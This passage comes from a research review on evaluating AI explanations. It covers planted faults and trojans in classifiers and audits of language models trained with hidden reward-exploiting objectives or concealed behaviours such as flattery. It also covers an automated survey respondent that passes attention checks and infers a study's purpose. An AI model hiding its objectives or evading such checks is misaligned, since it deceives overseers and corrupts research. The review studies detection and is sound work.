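Uncertain outcomes also complicate the idea of over-reliance. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications for which the AI gives identical advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If over-reliance means accepting advice that turns out to be wrong, a loan officer who follows it both times relied on the AI too much in only one case, though she could not tell the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether she followed the AI where she had reason to expect it to do better than she would. This standard is fairer, but researchers have to work out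 what she could reasonably have expected.

### How much an explanation could help

Decision theory offers a way to do this. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that most user studies don't establish how well anyone could have done, so readers can't tell whether an explanation was useless or the task left no room for improvement. She draws on *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), a paper she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun.

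A researcher first has to specify the decision problem: the possible states of the world, the actions open to the participant, what the participant sees before acting (the *signal*), and a rule that scores each action in each state. In Hullman's example, an auditor has to decide whether someone trained a language model on toxic comments. The auditor sees a prompt, the model's reply and a list of sparse autoencoder features, then chooses whether to flag the model and earns a point for a correct choice.

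The researcher can then calculate two scores for an ideal decision-maker who knows all the probabilities. If u(d, s) is the score for action d in state s, and x is the signal, then

baseline = max over d of E[u(d, s)]

benchmark = E[max over d of E[u(d, s) | x]]

The baseline is the best score possible without seeing the signal, and the benchmark is the best score possible with it. The difference is the *value of information*. If it is small, even perfect use of the signal would barely help, so the task can't show whether an explanation is any good.

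In the review experiments, for example, if half of the reviews were positive, the best score without any signal would be 50%. With the AI's answer it would be 84%, a gain of 34 points. Adding the AI's confidence would not raise the score further. Bansal and colleagues report that the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the less confident half, so someone who knew only its answer and which half a review was in should accept the AI's answer every time. The workers' 89% must therefore have come partly from reading the reviews. They could still have used the confidence scores to decide where to read closely, since the less confident half contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes.

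Hullman also concludes, more generally, that an explanation calculated from the model and the input, as most are, can't raise the benchmark. She admits this is counterintuitive. An ideal decision-maker who already has the input and knows the probabilities learns nothing from such an explanation. For example, an ideal reasoner would solve the maze at once without being shown the path. These explanations are useful only if they help real people get closer to the benchmark. An encyclopedia passage that the participant hasn't seen can raise the benchmark itself, because it adds information to the signal.

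The framework also exposes a common flaw, which is that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse the results with another. Even the review experiments, with their carefully designed pay, have a mild version of this problem. Workers earned an extra 50 cents if their accuracy passed 90%, but the researchers compared average accuracy. A worker heading for 84% therefore had a reason to gamble on disagreeing with the AI, and could have looked like a poor judge of its advice while sensibly trying for the bonus.

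Hullman would also ask participants how probable they think each state is, and pay them in a way that rewards honest answers. In the audit, someone who fails to flag a toxic model may have learned nothing from the features, or she may have concluded that toxic training was likely and still not flagged the model. Her decision alone doesn't show which happened, and she needs a better explanation only in the first case.

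## Finding planted faults in a model

In Hullman's audit example, the researcher can grade the auditor's answer because she knows whether anyone trained the model on toxic comments. With a real-world model, she usually wouldn't know. If people studied its heatmaps and reported no fault, the model might not have one, or they might have missed it. Researchers solve this problem by putting a fault into the model themselves, so they know the correct diagnosis and can count how many people reach it.

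The task also resembles one that safety work requires. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that some models are right for the wrong reasons, which is hard to see from their predictions and does not show up in standard accuracy scores. A network that recognises wolves by the snow will score well if the wolves in the test photographs are standing in snow. Barez and colleagues argue similarly for studying the insides of language models, because tests of behaviour may not catch a model that behaves well only to deceive its developers.

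### Deciding whether a model is fit to sell

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning, so they were not typical crowdworkers. They saw four photographs of dogs at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and a heatmap. They rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

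One set of photographs came with the output of a sound model. The others showed the effects of four faults:

- The researchers had trained the model on photographs with random breed labels.
- They had replaced the weights in its last layer with random numbers, as in the scrambling test for heatmaps.
- They had given a sound model breeds it had never seen.
- They had given each breed its own background in the training photographs, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for Chihuahuas, so that the model could ignore the dog.

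The last fault is a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

Participants firmly rejected the model in the first three cases, and they mostly gave its wrong labels as the reason, not the heatmaps. Anyone who sees a pug labelled "beagle" has no need of a heatmap. The model that relied on backgrounds was a harder case, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds and the labels were therefore probably right. The average ratings were:

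| Heatmap | Sound model | Model that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on the model's labels, and that participants were unsure about the model with the spurious cue, since some still recommended it. The conclusion about labels partly reflects the choice of faults, because three of the four produced visibly wrong labels. For the fault that produced no visibly wrong labels, ratings fell by more than 1.5 points with two of the three kinds of heatmap, and most participants said the heatmap did not highlight what they expected. With Integrated Gradients, however, participants rated the faulty model slightly above the sound one.

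Nobody did the task without heatmaps, so the heatmaps may not account for all of the participants' success. Participants could see for themselves that every beagle was standing in a canyon, and they also knew something about dogs. The researchers say it is unclear whether people would still rely on the labels in an unfamiliar field, where they couldn't tell whether a label was right.

Heatmaps would probably not have exposed bad training labels in any case. In a separate comparison without participants, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog photographs. They compared the heatmaps for the mislabelled photographs with those from a model trained on the correct labels. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method they tried.

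### A cue that nobody suspects

The heatmaps could reveal the spurious backgrounds only because the photographs contained them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model that diagnoses knee arthritis from X-rays but relies on a hospital's tag in the image. If she suspects the tag, she can check whether the heatmap highlights it in an X-ray that has one. Otherwise, she may look only at X-rays without tags, where the heatmap can't show that the model relies on them.

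Other kinds of explanation have the same limitation. *TCAV* measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a concept, which the user defines by collecting images that show it. The engineer will learn about the tag only if she thinks to collect images with tags. *Influence functions* rank the training images by how much they affected the model's performance on a particular test image. If the test image has a tag, many of the top-ranked training images will have one too, but she must happen to choose a tagged test image and then notice that those training images also have tags.

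The researchers planted three cues: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each went with a single class, such as hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model f used a cue c to predict class j, they calculated its *spurious score*:

score = P[f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j]

Here x + c is the image x with the cue added. The score is the probability that adding the cue switches the prediction to j. A model counted as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class. Without this check, the planted cue might not have affected a model's predictions, and a participant who found nothing wrong would have been right.

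Even when the researchers knew about the tag, the heatmaps could be misleading. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For tagged photographs of dogs, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 with the faulty model and 0.73 to 0.81 with the sound one, which ignored the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted might have concluded that either model relied on it. The gap was wider for the hand X-rays, at 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one. For the blurred background, the faulty models' heatmaps barely resembled the ideal, with scores of 0.13 to 0.35.

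In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers told one group, chosen at random, about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, training images ranked by influence, or no explanation. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
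|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The faulty model's median rating fell below the midpoint only when people had been told about the possible cues and also saw TCAV explanations. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the cue is unknown. The table supports a slightly milder conclusion, because even without a warning, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people with no explanation rated them the same. Still, a rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a company from using the model. Medians on a five-point scale are also a crude measure. For example, people who were told about the cues but saw no explanation rated the faulty model a full point higher than the sound one, probably by chance.

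*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some kinds of explanation may be effective at revealing unknown spurious cues. It proposes a method for comparing how well different kinds do this. But even if the explanations of faulty and sound models differ measurably, a person with only one model still has to tell from its explanations whether it is faulty.

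### Finding the trigger of a trojan

A *trojan* is a fault that someone trains into a model so that a particular feature of the input, the *trigger*, forces a particular output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier and tested whether interpretability methods could help people find the triggers.

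To plant one trojan, the researchers pasted a smiley emoji into one in every 3,000 training images, labelled those images "bullfrog" and trained the network further. The network then classified 95.8% of test images containing the emoji as bullfrogs. After all the trojans had been planted, its accuracy on ordinary images was only 2.9 percentage points lower, so a standard test would have shown little sign of them.

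There were four trojans of each of three types:

- A *patch* trojan responds to a small picture pasted anywhere in the image, such as the emoji.
- A *style* trojan responds when a program redraws the whole image in a certain texture. Elephant skin, for example, made the network answer "ice cream".
- A *natural feature* trojan responds to an object that is already in the scene. To plant these, the researchers changed only the labels, so that a photograph containing a fork became a "cicada".

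Some trojans worked only with a combination of features. For example, a green star changed the prediction to "orangutan" only when it was on a picture of a wallet.

Heatmaps are a poor tool for this search because they need an image that contains the trigger. The researchers still tested 16 attribution methods on images with the trigger and measured how closely each heatmap matched the position of the patch. Only *occlusion*, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently did better than an edge detector.

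They therefore concentrated on *feature synthesis*, which builds new images that push the network towards a chosen output. If a smiley forces the answer "bullfrog", an image optimised for "bullfrog" may contain something like a smiley. They compared seven existing methods and two new ones. Four were versions of feature visualisation, and one, TABOR, was designed to recover triggers. Another produced *adversarial patches*, small images optimised to fool the network wherever someone pastes them. Those patches often look like noise to people, so a related method, *robust feature-level adversaries*, uses an image generator to make them.

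Both new methods built on this last one. One retrained the generator to produce many patches. The other, SNAFUE, searched about 265,000 natural images for those the network represented most like the generated patches, so people saw real pictures instead of synthetic ones.

For each trojan, a participant saw ten images from one method and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, with 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all nine.

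With the best method, people picked the right trigger 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, the share who did recognise it was

(0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.42

The methods based on robust feature-level adversaries did best, along with one version of feature visualisation. TABOR and two other versions of feature visualisation did not convincingly succeed. People who saw the images from all nine methods did better still, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method helped people find the style trojans.

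These scores overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Casper and colleagues gave each method the output the trojan forced and, where it mattered, the kind of image it worked on. An engineer with a suspect network would have 1,000 possible outputs to investigate and no list of eight triggers to choose from. Participants also could not answer that there was no trojan, so the test did not measure false alarms.

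### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a public competition on the same benchmark, held at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and 100 people took the multiple-choice test with each of the four featured entries. Yun and colleagues beat the earlier 49% with a modified generator method.

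Entrants could also try to identify four secret natural feature trojans using any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | What it produced | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Generated patches | 4 of 4 |
| Nicolson | Lists of words | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Synthetic images | 3 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Generated images with captions | 3 of 4 |
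| Nguyen (SNAFUE) | Natural images | 1 of 4 |

This test was harder in one respect, because the people guessing had no list of options this time. But they were the researchers who had built the methods, and they knew which four outputs to investigate.

Both entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson had a language model suggest words related to the ImageNet classes, measured how sensitive each network was to each word, and kept the words on which the two networks differed most. Yun and colleagues looked for classes that the trojaned network mixed up and the clean one did not. This kind of comparison is useful if someone may have tampered with a public model, but it doesn't help with a fault that was in the model from the start, because there is no clean version to compare.

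When Tagade and Rumbelow optimised an image for a class, the features that the network had learned from real pictures of that class tended to obscure the trojan. This problem may affect searches done without a clean version of the model. They changed what the program optimised for, but their results still showed the problem.

Crowdworkers again failed to identify the style trojans with any of the methods. Casper and colleagues suggest that either current methods can't reproduce a style or crowdworkers can't recognise one. Researchers could find out which by showing people images in the true style and seeing whether they pick that style from the list.

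### Hidden objectives in language models

In a language model, the planted fault can be a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing such errors, for example that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited other errors that it had encountered only in the documents.

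Four teams of researchers investigated the model, knowing nothing about this training. The three that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out odd behaviour, and searches of the training data.

The exercise shows that a determined team can find a hidden objective, but it provides little evidence about the value of the interpretability tools. Teams with access to the weights also had the training data, which contained documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. Only one team was in the restricted condition, so luck or skill could also explain the difference.

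*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools on a larger scale by replacing the teams with an AI agent. It consists of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, which the models do not admit to when asked directly. The agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only question the model, especially those that use another language model to write varied prompts. Tools for reading the model's internal activity sometimes helped. Some tools that gave useful evidence when tested alone did not improve the agent's investigations.

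So the tools have not reliably worked better than well-designed questioning. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues' tools did not help Claude predict the effects of edited prompts. In both cases a language model, not a person, used the tools.

### Marking an agent's findings

When researchers haven't planted a fault, they need another source of correct answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used published findings. They built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to analyse *circuits*, groups of components inside a language model that carry out a task together. For each component, the agent proposed a few hypotheses, tested them with experiments and revised them. A second language model, GPT-5, then tried to match the agent's description to one from the original human study.

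Across six published tasks, the agent seemed competitive with the human experts. On closer inspection, the researchers found several reasons to distrust that result.

The published answer may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one component of a small model as attending to the previous word or word fragment. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the component attended most to that position only 42% of the time, so an agent that correctly disagreed with the description might have been marked wrong.

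The agent may also have reached some answers without learning anything from its experiments. Claude showed signs of having memorised the findings for at least one task, and it could infer others from superficial cues.

Marking only the final answer hides such shortcuts. The researchers also tested a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in one go. It did about as well as the agent, which designed its own experiments and made an average of 14 tool calls per component. The agent's extra experiments apparently added little by this measure.

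Researchers who plant a fault in a model know the right answer, and keeping the fault secret also prevents memorisation. This protection may not last, because once a benchmark is public, later models may be trained on text that describes its faults. An agent can also find a planted fault by questioning the model and then wrongly attribute the discovery to its tools, so researchers still need to run the same agent without the tools. Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key. It tests whether components with similar descriptions can replace one another inside the model.

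### Are planted faults too easy or too strange?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted fault may not resemble a natural one. Casper and colleagues raise this objection to their own work, noting that planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between trigger and output, so finding the trojan may be much easier than real debugging.

Their own results suggest that what the trigger looks like, and whether a method can draw it, matter more than the strength of the link. Nobody found the style trojans, which worked on 82% to 100% of images, while two entrants found all four secret trojans, which worked on only 18% to 40%.

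Some of the planted faults are odd, since no ordinary dataset would teach a network that forks are cicadas. The researchers reply that the network learns this in much the same way as an ordinary one learns to associate forks with food. Other planted faults closely resemble natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues, who planted the hospital tags, cite a real hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner. Realistic faults are harder to plant, however. According to *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, a planted cue has to be natural but also easy enough to learn that the model verifiably picks it up. The second requirement favours conspicuous cues such as tags and stripes.

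If planted faults are easier to find, testing a method on them is still informative, but a failure shows much more than a success. The organisers of the trojan competition call their benchmark a basic sanity check. A method that can't reveal a strong, simple fault when the affected output is already known is unlikely to reveal a subtle one. Even a failure is limited evidence, because a method that can't draw elephant skin may still be good at revealing objects. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much a failure on 12 trojans should count against a method.

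A more direct reply is to use methods that did well on planted faults to look for natural ones. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, SNAFUE found that adding a picture of a cat to an image of an envelope could change the label to "carton", and that adding young children to an image of a bicycle built for two could change the label to "tricycle". It also found working attacks for all nine cases in which earlier researchers had fooled an ImageNet network by pasting one natural image into another. The SNAFUE researchers judged these images themselves and did not test whether crowdworkers could work out the faults from them. They acknowledge that interpretability tools have uncovered comparatively few previously unknown faults.

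## Who takes the test: crowdworkers, experts and automated respondents

Most participants in these experiments were lay people doing an unfamiliar task for a small fee. The intended users of explanations are often specialists, such as doctors or fraud analysts, who know the subject and face the consequences of their mistakes. For some tasks, expertise hardly matters. When Borowski and colleagues tested feature visualisation, people who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Expertise could matter much more when judging a model's output requires knowledge of the subject.

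### Trivia experts and novices

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave the same explanations to experts and to crowdworkers. Their participants played Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. Players can interrupt the question to answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so players have to judge how early to risk an answer.

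Each player had a computer teammate that updated its guess every four words. The researchers randomly switched three kinds of explanation on and off: a list of the computer's top guesses with their scores, highlighted words in the question, and *evidence* (passages from the training data that best matched the question). One question described an essay by someone who refused to pay a poll tax during the Mexican-American War, and the evidence was a passage about Thoreau refusing to pay that tax. Three experts who saw it correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before the question was half over, while no expert without it answered correctly until 72% of the way through.

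Feng and Boyd-Graber analyzed results from 30 experts from a Quizbowl forum and 30 novices from Mechanical Turk. Without explanations, the novices answered much later than the experts. With explanations, they answered about as early as the experts but were right less often, and Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the computer too much. The experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions, though they sometimes ignored good ones too. Three experts rejected a correct guess of Copernicus when the evidence contained a confusing "not".

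The most helpful type of explanation also differed between the groups, with highlights working best for experts and evidence for novices. Experts benefited further from seeing both together, but novices didn't, perhaps because they had too much to read at once. A researcher who tested only crowdworkers would have picked the wrong explanation for the experts.

Expertise may not be the cause, however. The experts competed against each other, while the crowdworkers played alone because the researchers thought the game was already hard enough for them. Motivation also differed. The crowdworkers usually stopped after the 20 required questions, whereas seven experts, who could win a prize for finishing, answered all 160.

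### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Two studies tested explanations on the same three fraud analysts doing their real job, but came to different conclusions. In the first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts accepted or rejected online purchases that were hard for a retailer's fraud model to classify. They first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation as well. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

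The analysts were right 62% of the time with the details alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with explanations. The score seemed to make them less accurate, and the explanations seemed to reverse part of that loss, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, brought the experiment closer to the analysts' work. Half of the purchases in the first study were fraudulent, but the real rate was 15%, so they used that. They let the analysts escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also replaced accuracy with *percent dollar regret* (PDR):

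PDR = (revenue lost through wrong decisions) / (revenue possible with perfect decisions)

By their estimates, letting a fraudulent purchase through costs the retailer three times its value, and blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value. Measuring lost revenue instead of accuracy makes a big difference. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate, better than any condition in the experiment. But if all purchases had the same value, that analyst would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the 8.9% that the analysts lost when they had the score.

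| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (PDR) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| With random features (placebo) | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant details (placebo) | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

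This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down. Analysts had the highest accuracy and the lowest revenue with LIME, though neither result differed significantly from the score alone. The real explanations did no better than the placebos, one of which listed facts such as the last two digits of the buyer's IP address.

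The analysts nevertheless said they were sure of more of their decisions with LIME (36%) than with the score (24%), though they escalated about as many purchases as before. Crowdworkers in the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues similarly liked the explanations but judged the reviews no better with them. On this point, at least, the crowdworker result seems to hold for professionals.

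Three analysts is a very small sample, even with 500 purchases in each condition. The conditions came in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed after the first stage, and the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations before they saw the placebos. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, nobody can tell which change reversed the effect of the score.

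### Doctors and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) also tested both kinds of participant in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. They used a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts features that people have names for, such as scaly skin, and then bases its diagnosis on them. Users can change a predicted feature with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changes. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten images each. A separate group of 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a similar model suggesting moves.

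The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time when they had adjusted a concept and 82% when they hadn't. The model was right on 70% of the images, so Furby and colleagues think the sliders helped the doctors trust it about as much as its accuracy warranted. The blackjack players agreed with the model 87% of the time after an adjustment and 77% otherwise, which the researchers see as a possible sign of too much trust.

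There is only weak evidence that the same tool made experts more sceptical and lay people more trusting. The 87% counts agreement with any of the model's suggestions, including those it made after the player had moved the sliders. Agreement with the original suggestion was 77% in both cases. Participants also chose when to use the sliders, so the doctors may have used them when they already doubted the diagnosis. Because the experts and lay people did different tasks, the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

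### Pay and effort

In an experiment with an AI adviser, a crowdworker paid a flat fee finishes fastest by accepting every answer the AI gives. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that paying more for correct answers reduced this over-reliance.

Researchers can also penalize careless answers. Feng and Boyd-Graber required their crowdworkers to finish with a positive score, which they probably could not do by guessing wildly. The stakes of a real job are harder to recreate. The fraud analysts said they treated the purchases as they would a client's, but the transactions were old and no money was at risk.

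### From careless workers to chatbots

Researchers worried about who was answering long before chatbots. Their usual defence is an *attention check*, a question with an obvious answer. It catches people who aren't reading, but some respondents were dishonest rather than careless. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk accounts and swapping tips for getting into surveys. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and were answering for the money.

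Chatbots made it easy to produce fluent answers too. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues warned about crowdworkers using language models for writing tasks such as summarising scientific text. In a 2024 survey on Prolific, 34% of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. These figures don't show how common AI use is in general, because they come from tasks where using a chatbot is especially tempting, and people also copy text for innocent reasons.

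### A respondent that passes the checks

For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys by itself, using OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. It answers as a person with a set age, income and level of education, and uses its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and types one key at a time with occasional typos.

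Westwood gave the automated respondent 20 attention checks, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. He also tried *reverse shibboleths*, tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly. The respondent declined 97.7% of these, as a person might.

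The finding most relevant to experiments on explanations is that the program could often work out what a study was for. In a replication of a political science experiment, it guessed the purpose correctly in 85% of runs with one version of the questions and 96% with the other. Westwood warns that such a respondent could produce the result the researcher hopes for. In a test of a new kind of explanation, that result would usually be that the explanation helps.

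Westwood's experiment shows what a program can do, but not whether programs are already doing it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that completing a survey is much easier than keeping up an account on a platform that checks identities and monitors behaviour over time, which his program never had to do. They also complain that Westwood did not release his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, but their distinction is sound.

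### What workers actually did

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers by time to find when they had used ChatGPT during a study. All of them used ChatGPT at least once a week, and the records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. A language model then classified each exchange that took place during a study by whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. These classifications matched the lead researcher's on 88 of 100 submissions.

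ChatGPT had supplied part of an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%. About 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, but most did so rarely. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for the rest. The instructions had visibly prohibited AI in 60 of the assisted submissions that reached a payment decision, and researchers paid for all 60.

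The sample left out people who seldom use ChatGPT, which would make the rate too high for Prolific as a whole. But three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, and the researchers did not see those conversations, which could make the rate too low. The workers were also volunteers. Of 2,884 people who qualified, 767 donated their chat history, and 425 of those later supplied their Prolific records. The two requests came months apart, so people probably didn't withhold their histories to avoid the comparison. But someone running automated accounts would have little reason to take part, so the study provides almost no evidence about programs like Westwood's.

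The rate also varies between studies. Longer submissions and better-paid ones were both more likely to involve ChatGPT, so higher pay won't necessarily prevent chatbot use. Experiments on explanations tend to be long and demanding, so their rate could well be above the 1% average.

Asking workers directly is a poor alternative. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study, and a method that hid individual answers raised this only to 14%. The workers with linked records averaged about 1,750 submissions, which gave them many chances to use AI, but the gap between 14% and 68% is still hard to explain unless many people forget using it or don't admit it.

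### Differences between platforms

Estimates of the share of respondents that are fully automated vary widely. Sehgal and colleagues cite a study by Gordon and colleagues that puts the share at no more than 1% on most platforms. Two of that study's authors work for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave the same survey, with hidden tests for AI, to respondents on seven platforms and to 211 people in person. Of the people surveyed in person, all known to be human, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. On Prolific 6% failed, which is not significantly more. The failure rate was 11% on CloudResearch Connect, 20% on a Qualtrics panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

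These estimates may be too high, because a person who looks up answers or pastes text can fail too. The Mechanical Turk sample also had only 100 respondents. Even so, its result is a bad sign for the platform, which supplied most of the participants in experiments on explanations. Most of those experiments predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so their workers may have been careless but were not using today's chatbots. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

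### What bad responses cost

Suppose that a share c of the participants in each group answer at random. If attentive people score s₁ with an explanation and s₀ without, and guessing scores g, the two group averages are (1 − c)s₁ + cg and (1 − c)s₀ + cg. The guessing terms cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

observed effect = (1 − c) · (s₁ − s₀)

The measured effect shrinks to (1 − c) times its true size. The number of participants needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so the study needs roughly 1/(1 − c)² times as many people if the spread of scores stays about the same.

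| Share answering at random | Effect that remains | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.02 times |
| 6% | 94% | 1.13 times |
| 10% | 90% | 1.23 times |
| 30% | 70% | 2.04 times |
| 41% | 59% | 2.87 times |

At 10%, a study that needed 100 people per group would need 123. In a simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations fell to 0.36 when 10% of responses were AI-assisted, which matches the formula.

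Recruiting more people only makes up for random answers. A language model's answers aren't random, and it may make more use of an explanation than a person would. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy by 2 points and the weaker language model's by about 31. If one in ten respondents had been that model, the average gain would have been 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 31 = 4.9 points, more than double the human gain. A larger sample would only have made the wrong figure more precise. Sehgal and colleagues mention a simulation of a different outcome in which AI use at 4.4% inflated the result by 2.3 percentage points.

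The formula also fails if the groups differ in how many people answer badly. Explanations make a task longer, and if that leads more people in the explanation group to use a chatbot, the comparison between groups is biased.

### Which safeguards still work

Attention checks can still catch careless people, but passing one is no longer evidence that a respondent is human. A good approval rating doesn't help much either, since researchers approve nearly all AI-assisted work. Programs that detect AI-written text are built for long passages, as *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes, but survey answers are short. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions, while about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved fixed-format answers such as choices or ratings.

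Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests and kept the five that fewer than 2% of the people tested in person failed and more than 40% of the commercial AI agents failed:

- a record of typing, which flags text that appears too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes
- a reverse shibboleth in several parts
- two hidden instructions, in transparent text that only software would read, to give an unlikely answer
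- reCAPTCHA, a service that looks for non-human use of a web page

The rejected tests included a standard attention check, questions about impossible events and a question about whether the respondent had used AI. Some of the 12 caught almost no agents, and more than 16% of the real people failed others. Without the people tested in person for comparison, the researchers could have mistaken wrong answers to a hard question for widespread fraud.

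The five tests together caught every agent that worked alone, except one whose designer knew the tests in advance. They were less reliable when a person helped the agent, and ChatGPT's Atlas browser then failed only 67% of the time, although a flaw in the survey may have lowered that figure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use a chatbot for only some of their answers, which is the behaviour Sehgal and colleagues measured.

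Typing records are hard to use in experiments on explanations because participants mostly click. A researcher could add a question that needs a typed answer, such as what rule the model seems to follow. This question would also help the researcher find out what participants had learned, which is why Baer and colleagues asked something similar.

To address occasional chatbot use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers on their record across many studies. Removing the heaviest 5% of users would have cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. A single research team sees only its own study, so the platforms would have to do most of the vetting.

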